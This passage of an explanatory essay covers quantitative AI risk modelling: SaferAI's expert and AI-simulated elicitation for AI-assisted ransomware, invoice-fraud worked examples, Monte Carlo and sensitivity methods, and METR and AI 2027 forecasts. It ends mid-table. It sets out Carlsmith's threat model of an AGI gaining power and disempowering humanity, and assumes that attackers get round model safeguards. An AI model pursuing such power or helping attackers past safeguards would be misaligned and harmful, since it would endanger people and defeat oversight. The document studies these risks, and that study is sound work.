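SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of SaferAI's nine scenarios, in which a criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. The model had ten parameters to estimate, each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to provide 50 sets of bounds, best guesses and reasons, then do it again after an online discussion. "Superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion and questioned the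 experts' reasons. To save effort, SaferAI left out steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time without AI. It also offered the experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises.

The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that price, all nine scenarios would cost about $90,000, a small sum for a leading AI company. Recruiting people would be harder, since only about one in five of those approached accepted. The nine who took part were also a convenience sample, so their views may not be typical of the profession.

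The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement grew with the capability of the imagined AI system. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

The experts also gave reasons for their estimates. Some thought that better AI would bring in few new attackers, because technical skill is not the main barrier. LockBit, a ransomware group, required new partners to deposit one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a known name. Others thought that newcomers could manage without a partner by reusing old ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about how much AI would help attackers move through a company's network. AI could automate hours of trial and error, but the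 failed attempts might set off alarms. The experts were especially divided on whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at getting a victim to pay.

An organiser also has to look for answers that don't seem to make sense. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI capability, which could have been a considered view or a sign of fatigue. Often the organiser can only tell which it was if the expert has given a written reason.

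The team also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that the ranges always widened as the distance grew. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident far from the average as they were near it. These correlations don't measure calibration, because an expert who disagrees with the group may be right. The study couldn't test calibration because nobody knows the true values.

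A different group might also have given different answers. An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked two panels for the chance that attackers with AI help could develop a piece of malware. The baseline without AI was 25 per cent. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the two panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points over five levels of AI capability. That is a large gap for one step, and a full model multiplies many steps together.

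### From benchmark tasks to risk

The nine experts estimated the effect of imaginary AI models, each defined by the hardest benchmark task it could solve more than nine times out of ten. They were to assume that the model could do all the easier tasks and would usually fail at harder ones. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if it had full access to such a model. The experts gave answers for five tasks of increasing difficulty, so the team could draw a curve relating each parameter to benchmark score and read off a value for any new model.

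SaferAI took its tasks from two benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) consists of 40 exercises from professional hacking competitions and measures their difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each one, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had an AI model rank the tasks and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the ranking.

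The curve gives an estimate for a new model without another eight weeks of work, but real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best AI system that the team knew of for BountyBench had solved five tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. To place it on the curve, the team added the five positions, which gives 113, and found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than that. This run has 14 tasks, since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105. The team therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. It is unclear whether this made the risk look too high or too low.

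Relevance is a bigger problem, because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom. The experts had to infer these abilities from hacking exercises, which many of them said was hard. One expert argued that the inference had become weaker because developers now train models heavily on technical problems, and a model can get much better at these without becoming a better writer. The choice of benchmark also affected the estimates of uplift, which rose more steeply with task difficulty for parameters linked to BountyBench than for those linked to Cybench. This is either because BountyBench is more realistic or because the tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

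The curve also ends at the hardest task. Once models can solve nearly all the tasks, their scores no longer show which model is more dangerous. SaferAI is now working on other kinds of evidence, including records of real incidents and tests on simulated company networks. These may be more relevant, but they are harder to arrange on a single scale.

### A check with false estimates

For the baseline figures, SaferAI relied on one cybersecurity expert to review each model, and it tested one of these reviewers. Murray and colleagues gave him a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had changed, along with the reasons for them. They raised the chance that attackers could run their code from 50 to 85 per cent, and the chance that they could gain an administrator's powers from 70 to 90 per cent. They cut the chance of collecting valuable files from 90 to 25 per cent. The reviewer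 objected that the first two figures were too high and the third too low, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

The evidence for that is thin. Murray and colleagues had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, so he was looking for them, as an ordinary reviewer would not be. Two of his objections were mild. He called the first estimate "probably a little high" and suggested 60 per cent, and he said only that the second also felt a little high. The paper does not report how often he objected to the nine genuine estimates, which matters because a reviewer who objected to everything would also catch every error. Three cases are also too few, since someone who notices only 37 per cent of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

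The check does show that the written reasons may do little to constrain the number. To support the false 85 per cent, the team cited the same statistic about security alerts that had supported the original 50 per cent. A better test would use several reviewers, give them no warning, include smaller errors, and count false alarms as well as successes.

### AI systems as estimators

Because the human study was so demanding, SaferAI used it for only one scenario. For the other eight, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated the uplift while playing the roles of five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values. Most of SaferAI's published findings about AI and cyberattacks therefore depend on how good these estimates are.

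In early tests, the estimator's results distinguished harder Cybench tasks from easier ones and changed sensibly when the team made the attackers stronger or the defences better. On the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues could compare it with the nine experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so if an estimator puts the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each at half the experts' figures, its total will be one-eighth of theirs. In SaferAI's comparison, the increase in risk was much larger with the human estimates, in some cases more than ten times as large.

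The AI estimates also varied less than the human ones, and a second round did not noticeably improve them. Some were inconsistent, with less uplift estimated for a model that could solve a harder task.

A subtler fault affected other scenarios. In two of the nine models, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because the estimator predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder the attackers. But the estimator also tended to replace wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose a baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range from 5 to 100. Its average is well above 10 because of the long upper end. If the estimator keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the average drops to about 10, and the risk seems to fall even though the scenario is no safer.

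Lorenz and Fritz tested the approach more broadly, though Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyber study, so the test is not entirely independent. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' scores. With the two strongest models they tried, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, against 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels did much worse without the names of the systems and the benchmark, so they were using what they already knew about them. The test checks estimates against known answers, but predicting a benchmark score from 20 similar scores is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

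The ranges were less reliable than the estimates, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz also found that simulated experts run on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of one another's views. When two different models simulated the same expert, their answers differed by more than 4 points in both rounds. Five experts simulated by one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five. An organiser who wants to know how uncertain an estimate is should use several different models and compare their first-round answers.

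On SaferAI's pilot question, one AI panel's estimate was closer to a human panel's than the two human panels' estimates were to each other. On sea levels in 2050 under strong warming, both AI panels gave estimates of about half the human median. Neither result shows whether the AI or human panels were right.

A clear advantage of AI estimators is that an organiser can run them again at almost no cost. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the sea-level briefing, one panel's medians fell by 11 to 28 per cent. This matters a good deal for AI risk, where a study using human experts may be out of date soon after it ends. It would be sensible to use AI systems to test the questions, make first estimates and update old ones, and to save the human experts for quantities that the AI systems disagree on or that most affect the result.

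### Forecasting contests and rare harms

These tests used models from 2025, and AI forecasting has improved since then. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Their lead in spring 2025 was 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI systems (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

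The forecasting contests don't show whether AI systems can estimate the risk of a catastrophe as well as the best people can, or how good the best people are at it. Contest questions resolve within months, so forecasters get regular feedback, and recent news often contains strong clues. But forecasters get almost no feedback on their estimates of rare harms. Many of these estimates also depend on a condition, such as a certain AI capability, and can't be scored if the condition is never met.

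Scores are also insensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1 per cent and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent, a risk model that uses the forecast will understate the expected harm by a factor of ten. Yet the error worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. Saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent worsens the score by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore win contests despite being badly wrong about rare events.

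Waiting to see what happens does little to show which estimate is better. In the biosecurity study, the median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year without the new AI capabilities and 1.5 per cent with them. If the capabilities arrive and 2028 then passes without an epidemic, someone who had stayed at 0.3 per cent will have given that outcome a 99.7 per cent chance, and someone who had moved to 1.5 per cent will have given it 98.5 per cent, so the year only slightly favours the lower estimate. It would take about 250 such years in a row, with the risk unchanged, to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

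A modeller can get better evidence of forecasters' accuracy by scoring them on parts of the scenario that can be checked later, such as how many ransomware groups are active next year or what share of victims pay. Good scores would be a reason to trust the same people or AI systems on similar parameters, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of the chance of an attack unlike any before.

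## Calculating with uncertain numbers

Once every step has an estimate, the modeller combines them into a figure for the whole risk. If each input is a single number, this takes little more than multiplication. It gets harder when the inputs are ranges, when they depend on one another, or when a few rare cases cause most of the harm. An invented example of invoice fraud is small enough to work through by hand.

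Criminals pose as a company's supplier and send an invoice with their own bank details. The fraud succeeds only if the invoice reaches someone who handles payments, that person believes it, and the payment goes through before anyone checks with the real supplier.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 150 |
| Chance that the message arrives | 0.5 | 0.7 |
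| Chance that the employee believes it | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the payment goes through | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$5 million** | **$31.5 million** |

Without AI, the groups make 10,000 attempts a year and 1 per cent succeed, which gives 100 frauds. With AI, they make 30,000 attempts and 2.1 per cent succeed, which gives 630.

### The arithmetic of gates

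The three steps belong under an AND gate, so the modeller multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose AI gives the criminals another method for the second step, a phone call in a cloned voice, which raises that step's probability from 0.2 to 0.3. The email and the call belong under an OR gate, because either one is enough. The email convinces 20 per cent of employees and the call convinces 12.5 per cent. Adding the two gives 32.5 per cent, which double-counts the employees who would fall for both. The modeller instead multiplies the chances of failure, 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, and subtracts the result from 1 to get 0.3. This assumes that the call works as well on people who saw through the email as on everyone else.

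If the criminals can try only one method, a CHOICE gate replaces the OR gate. If they always pick the better method, they succeed 20 per cent of the time, and voice cloning does not raise that rate.

Both methods still depend on the payment going through. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate a shared step once, instead of calculating the probability of each complete route and combining the results with an OR. In the fraud example, combining the complete routes would raise the calculated chance of getting from a delivered message to a completed payment from 3 to 3.2 per cent, because it would treat the same payment as having two independent chances of going through.

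Subtracting from 1 also gives the chance that a group succeeds at least once in a year. Without AI this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. With AI it is 1 − 0.979¹⁵⁰, or about 96 per cent.

### Dividing up an increase

AI makes the expected loss 6.3 times as large, and a company may want to know how much of that increase comes from each change. Trying the changes one at a time can't show this, because the amount each one adds depends on which others are already in place. Tripling the attempts adds $10 million if it comes first, but $21 million if it comes last.

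Logarithms solve this because they turn multiplication into addition. The increase is 3 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 6.3. The natural logarithms of the three factors are 1.10, 0.34 and 0.41, which, apart from rounding, add up to 1.84, the logarithm of 6.3. Dividing each logarithm by 1.84 gives its factor's share of the increase, which is about 60 per cent for more attempts, 18 per cent for better delivery and 22 per cent for more convincing messages.

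Murray and colleagues divide the uplift in their nine cyberattack scenarios this way. They start from Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. For a product of factors, these values reduce to the logarithms. None of their four kinds of parameter dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because, in the AI estimator's reasoning, more attempts would raise the risk of arrest.

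These shares explain an increase, but they don't show where a safeguard would do the most good. The last step of the fraud has no share, because AI doesn't change it. Yet if more companies phoned their suppliers before paying, and this halved the chance that a payment goes through, the loss with AI would halve to $15.75 million. Undoing AI's whole effect on delivery would reduce it only to $22.5 million.

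### Fitting a distribution to an expert's range

Suppose an expert says that, with AI, the chance that an employee believes the message is most likely 0.3, and is 87 per cent confident that it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The modeller needs a curve that matches these answers.

Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution for probabilities, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and its peak is at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). For example, an expert might think 0.3 is the most likely value and be 87 per cent confident that the true value lies between 0.1 and 0.5. A program then tries different values of α and β until the curve peaks at 0.3 and has 87 per cent of its area in that range. Here α = 4 and β = 8 fit. A less confident expert with the same range would get a wider curve.

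The curve also implies figures that the expert never gave. It puts 11 per cent of the probability above 0.5 and 2 per cent below 0.1, and its average is 0.33 instead of 0.3. A curve from another family could match the same answers but divide that 13 per cent differently.

Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution for quantities that have no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. This is a version of the beta distribution stretched between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*. If its peak is at *m*, its average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The program adjusts the limits until the expert's range contains the stated share of the probability.

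### Running the model many times

Once each input has a distribution, the modeller can run a Monte Carlo simulation. The program below does this for the fraud example. For simplicity, it uses a PERT distribution for every uncertain input, with the lowest value, best guess and highest value in brackets. It also treats the three inputs that AI changes as known exactly in the baseline.

```
repeat 100,000 times:
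    groups   = draw(100, 200, 600)
    attempts = draw(50, 150, 400)
    arrives  = draw(0.5, 0.7, 0.9)
    believed = draw(0.1, 0.3, 0.5)
    paid     = draw(0.02, 0.1, 0.3)
    loss     = draw(20000, 50000, 200000)

    without_ai = groups * 50 * 0.5 * 0.2 * paid * loss
    with_ai    = groups * attempts * arrives * believed * paid * loss
    save without_ai, with_ai, and with_ai / without_ai

report the average and the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each
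```

The average loss with AI is about $77 million, more than twice the $31.5 million calculated from the single numbers, although the best guesses are the same. The average is higher because four of the ranges extend much further above the best guess than below it. For example, the best guess for the loss per fraud is $50,000, but the average of its distribution is $70,000. Multiplying the quantities together compounds several such differences, which is why Murray and colleagues call it statistically unsound to combine best guesses directly.

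The median is about $54 million, and 90 per cent of the runs fall between roughly $11 million and $220 million. The uplift is less uncertain, with 90 per cent of runs between about 3 and 14 times the baseline. The number of groups, the chance of payment and the loss per fraud are the same on both sides of the comparison, so errors in them cancel, provided the program uses the same draws for both totals, as it does here. Murray and colleagues similarly recommend using their results to make comparisons and set priorities, but not yet relying on the exact values.

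More runs make the calculation more precise, but they don't improve the ranges themselves. The average would typically be off by about $2.3 million with 1,000 runs and by about $0.2 million with 100,000.

Each run gives the average loss for one possible set of inputs and leaves out random variation from year to year. That variation hardly matters with around 1,100 frauds a year, but it matters a great deal for an attack expected once in ten years, because most years bring no loss and an occasional year brings a very large one. To include it, a modeller can add an inner loop that simulates individual years for each set of inputs drawn by the outer loop. Murray and colleagues use a single loop, so their ranges don't show how large the loss could be in a bad year.

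Analysts use the same technique for other threats with little data. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how simulation can turn an event tree for a nuclear attack by terrorists into likelihoods and consequences. It also warns that the results of such methods can depend heavily on the assumptions.

### Finding the inputs that matter

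The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and keeps the others at their best guesses. The second and third columns below give the resulting loss with AI.

| Input | Loss at lowest value | Loss at highest value | Approximate share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | $15.8 million | $94.5 million | 16% |
| Attempts per group | $10.5 million | $84 million | 19% |
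| Message arrives | $22.5 million | $40.5 million | 1% |
| Employee believes it | $10.5 million | $52.5 million | 9% |
| Payment goes through | $6.3 million | $94.5 million | 29% |
| Loss per success | $12.6 million | $126 million | 26% |

The last column uses the whole distribution of each input, not just its ends. The logarithm of the total is the sum of the logarithms of the inputs. If the inputs are independent, the variances (a measure of spread) of their logarithms add up to the variance of the total's logarithm, and each input contributes a share of it.

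More than half the uncertainty in the total loss comes from the chance of payment and the loss per fraud. AI affects neither in this model, so an analyst who wants a better estimate of the total should ask banks and insurers before running another test of an AI system. If the question is how many times larger AI makes the loss, those two inputs cancel, and about two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from the number of attempts. The best target for research therefore depends on the question, and analysts can compare targets exactly by calculating the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding.

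For a more complicated model, the modeller can fix one input and see how much the distribution of the total changes. A large change means the input is important. Murray and colleagues measured this change with Borgonovo's delta and found that the four kinds of parameter contributed about equally to the uncertainty. This is discouraging for anyone planning research, because no single measurement would narrow the range much.

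### When steps depend on one another

Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed at each 10 per cent of the time. The skilled groups complete both steps 81 per cent of the time and the unskilled groups 1 per cent, so the overall success rate is 41 per cent. Multiplying the average success rates for each step, 50 per cent and 50 per cent, gives only 25 per cent. The error grows with the number of steps. With six steps, the true figure is about 27 per cent, but multiplying the averages gives 1.6 per cent.

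The modeller can avoid this by asking for the conditional probability. A group that has completed the first step is probably skilled, so its chance of completing the second is 82 per cent, not 50, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 41 per cent. The modeller can also model skilled and unskilled groups separately and add up the results.

Under an OR gate, the same kind of dependence lowers the total. If the employees who believe a cloned voice are mostly those who would have believed the email anyway, the call adds few new victims. Safety engineers worry about this dependence in backup systems, because a backup offers little protection if a single event can disable both it and the main system. The National Academies therefore include outside events and human errors that affect several components at once in the calculation of a system's failure.

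Uncertainties can depend on one another too. If AI turns out to be more useful to criminals than expected, they will probably both make more attempts and write more convincing messages. The program above draws these inputs separately, so a high value for one is often paired with a low value for another. If the three inputs that AI changes always moved together, the 90 per cent range for the uplift would widen from about 3–14 times to about 1.6–20 times.

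### When rare cases cause most of the harm

Some losses vary so much that the typical case is a poor guide to the average. A common model for them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If the median loss is $1 million and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 2, the average is $1 million × e^(2²/2), or about $7.4 million, and only about 16 per cent of losses exceed it.

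The worst 5 per cent of cases, those above about $27 million, account for 64 per cent of the expected loss, and the worst 1 per cent account for 37 per cent. An expert who gives a sensible range from the 5th to the 95th percentile therefore leaves out the cases that account for most of the expected loss. Past data can also omit the worst cases. A record of 100 such losses has a 37 per cent chance of including none from the worst 1 per cent.

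Losses from invoice fraud have fairly thin tails, since a company's largest normal payment limits the loss. An attack that spreads through widely used software has no such limit. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and suggest modelling extreme cases separately. They add that a decision-maker may want the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount rather than the expected harm.

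In the ransomware study, the total based on the human experts' estimates had a mean above its 75th percentile, which indicates a heavy tail. A lognormal distribution, for example, has this property only if the standard deviation of its logarithm is above about 1.35. The tail grew even heavier as the hypothetical AI systems became more capable. The total based on the AI estimator's answers showed no such trend, which is a further reason to doubt that estimator on extreme outcomes.

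### SaferAI's simplifications

Murray and colleagues simplify all three of these matters, and each simplification probably makes their risk estimates too low.

A modeller can allow for attack methods nobody listed by adding a "leak" to an OR gate, which is a small probability that the attackers succeed by one of them. In the fraud example, a 5 per cent leak would raise the chance that the employee believes the message from 30 to 33.5 per cent. SaferAI sets its leaks to zero, so its models leave out these unlisted methods. The omission has a small effect where experts estimate a whole step, since they can allow for every method they know of, and a larger one where the model lists methods one by one. The effect is largest for unlikely steps, because a leak of 1 per cent roughly doubles a probability of 1 per cent.

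They also treat many inputs as independent, though not all. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and one benchmark score can affect several inputs. In each run, the program picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions, so a pessimist's estimates are used together. The draws are otherwise independent, which makes the ranges too narrow. Leaving out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers probably also makes the average too low.

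Finally, the distributions have thin tails, because they have fixed upper limits and the experts gave ranges for the average damage, not the damage from a single extreme attack. Murray and colleagues expect this to lead to an underestimate where damage is heavy-tailed.

Two other assumptions push the totals in the opposite direction. The models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's abilities despite any safeguards, and that defences stay constant. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption because determined users can still get round the safeguards of leading models, and they propose multiplying by the chance of obtaining access as safeguards improve. Nobody has measured these effects, so it isn't clear whether the totals are too high or too low overall.

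### Carlsmith's model and its reanalysis

A 2022 dispute shows how much can depend on these choices. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which had to happen. He multiplied single estimates of each step's probability to get a risk of about 5 per cent by 2070, which he later raised to about 10 per cent.

Bates, a health economist, replaced the single estimates with distributions in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that also appeared under the name Froolow. Bates adapted the six steps to a slightly different question, the risk from out-of-control AI once someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and collected answers from 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk.

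| Step, given the steps before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AGI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% |
| The AGI gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

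The averages multiply to 18.7 per cent. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. About half of them put the risk below 3 per cent, while around 5 per cent put it at 50 per cent or more. High and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. A single answer of 10 per cent cuts the total to a tenth of the product of the other steps, while an answer of 100 per cent leaves it unchanged.

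Bates's headline figure was 1.6 per cent. Bates had entered the essay in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at about 15 per cent and had said a figure below 3 per cent would greatly change its plans. Critics attacked Bates's estimate on several grounds.

One objection was that the 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the forecasts' odds together and takes a root, so very low forecasts pull it down sharply. For someone deciding what to do, the right figure is the ordinary average, which was 9.65 per cent for the same 5,000 forecasts. If a coin toss decides whether a risk is 1 per cent or 49 per cent, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent, and a fair bet should use that figure. The geometric mean of odds would give about 9 per cent.

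The distributions didn't cause the fall from 18.7 to 9.65 per cent either. When inputs are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their ordinary averages, however wide the distributions are. The survey averages in the table were also geometric means of odds, which are higher than ordinary averages when the probabilities are high. For answers of 50 and 99 per cent, the ordinary average is 74.5 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives 91 per cent.

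Another objection was that mixing respondents removed the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose one person answers 10 per cent at all six steps and another answers 99 per cent. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. If each forecast instead draws the answer for each step at random from either person, the average falls to 2.6 per cent. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the ordinary average from 9.65 to about 17 per cent. Bates acknowledged that the method was very sensitive to correlated answers. SaferAI avoids this error by drawing all the inputs for any one run from the same expert.

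A few extreme answers also had a large influence. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent.

These objections defeat the claim that the risk is 1.6 per cent, but part of the essay still holds. A wide distribution can put more than half its weight on low risks and still have a high average, which you can't see from a single number. It would be very valuable to find out whether the true situation is one of the many low-risk cases or one of the few very dangerous ones. But the distribution describes disagreement among 42 volunteers, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

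Handling the inputs differently cannot correct a chain with the wrong steps. Carlsmith's structure requires six things to go wrong, so doubt about any of them lowers the estimated risk. A critic could instead list five things that must all go right for humanity to be safe. If each had an 80 per cent chance, the estimated risk would be 67 per cent, and doubt about any of them would raise it.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises a later model in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that, for someone with no evidence either way, the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears. Four layers that each have an even chance of failing would all fail about 6 per cent of the time if independent, but 50 per cent if they always failed together.

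## Modelling change over time and deep uncertainty

SaferAI's cyber models cover the next 12 months and hold defences constant, and the invoice-fraud example also treats one year in isolation. Over a longer period, AI models improve, criminals and companies react to each other, and an AI developer may release a model early because a competitor is about to release one. Some changes feed back on themselves, as when AI systems help to build better AI systems. To model these changes, a modeller needs time-series statistics to estimate trends from noisy measurements, and differential equations or simulation to follow how quantities affect one another. Economics helps with modelling investment and growth, and game theory helps with modelling choices that depend on other people's choices.

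### Feedback, delay and competition

In the earlier example, invoice fraud with AI cost $31.5 million a year. Suppose the profits attract newcomers, so the number of criminal groups grows by half each year. If companies never react, the annual loss reaches $159 million in the fifth year. Now suppose that every $1 million lost in one year makes companies more careful and cuts the next year's chance of a payment going through by 1 per cent. If *L* is the year's loss in millions of dollars, then:

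next year's loss = 1.5 × *L* × (1 − *L*/100)

The loss is now $32.4 million in the second year and levels off at $33.3 million, where the effects of the newcomers and the extra care cancel out. If companies take a year longer to react, the loss climbs to $46 million in the third year and falls to $29 million in the sixth before it settles. An analyst with data from only the first three years would see a steep rise, and one with data from only the next three would see a fall, although the rules never changed.

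In this formula, companies react in a fixed way. Game theory covers cases where people choose how to react after considering what others will do. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to delay a release for safety tests. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each company, with A's value listed first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

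Whatever B does, A gains 1 by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although each would get more if both tested. A fine for skipping the tests changes nothing unless it costs each company more than 1, in which case both test. A risk model that gave each company a fixed 50 per cent chance of testing would miss this threshold.

When a system has hundreds of different actors, modellers often use an agent-based model, a simulation in which each actor follows its own rules. In a model of an epidemic, each simulated person has an age, a state of health and a set of contacts, and the modeller can see what happens if some people stay at home. In a model of fraud, each group of fraudsters could have its own skills and copy any competitor that earns more. But every rule is an assumption, and many different sets of rules can reproduce the same past events.

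### Extrapolating a trend

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the best public models have reached 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time needed to reach a given target is:

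months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

Going from 27 hours to 167 hours (about a month's work) takes 2.63 doublings. That is about 9.5 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or about 18 months if each takes seven, METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would move the 167-hour date by about a month. But a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by more than four months. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks,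 which ErnestScribbler could not test.

It is also hard to tell when a trend has changed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had scored about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then thought the forecast much too conservative, but METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the March score was weaker evidence of a change in trend than it seemed.

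Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested several measures of AI capability for a break in the trend. It found an acceleration on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Another measure had only about a year of data from before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, so the test had little power to detect a break.

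A trend on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly. The comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies.

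All these calculations assume exponential growth. A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off. If it had a ceiling of 1,000 hours, its growth rate at 27 hours would be only 2.7 per cent lower than that of an exponential curve with the same initial rate. No measurement of time horizons is precise enough to detect that difference, yet the exponential curve would pass 1,000 hours in about 19 months, which the logistic curve would never do. Data limit the shape of a curve only over the period they cover, so curves that fit the past equally well can give very different forecasts.

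### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A timelines model accompanied it. The model forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods had five steps:

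1. Start with a time horizon of 15 minutes, the longest for any model at the time. This version of the horizon requires success 80 per cent of the time, not 50.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half.
3. Choose a growth curve. On the exponential curve, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The superexponential curve had a weight of about 45 per cent.
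4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

A Monte Carlo simulation of these steps gave a range of dates. The team preferred the second method, which started from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They estimated when AI would master these tasks, then added time for several gaps between mastering a benchmark and doing the real job.

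In June a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model and its code. It mainly criticised the superexponential curve, on which *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table shows the result before any speed-up from AI research.

| Doublings from 15 minutes | Horizon in human working time | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
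| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | about 130 years | 90 months | 40 months |
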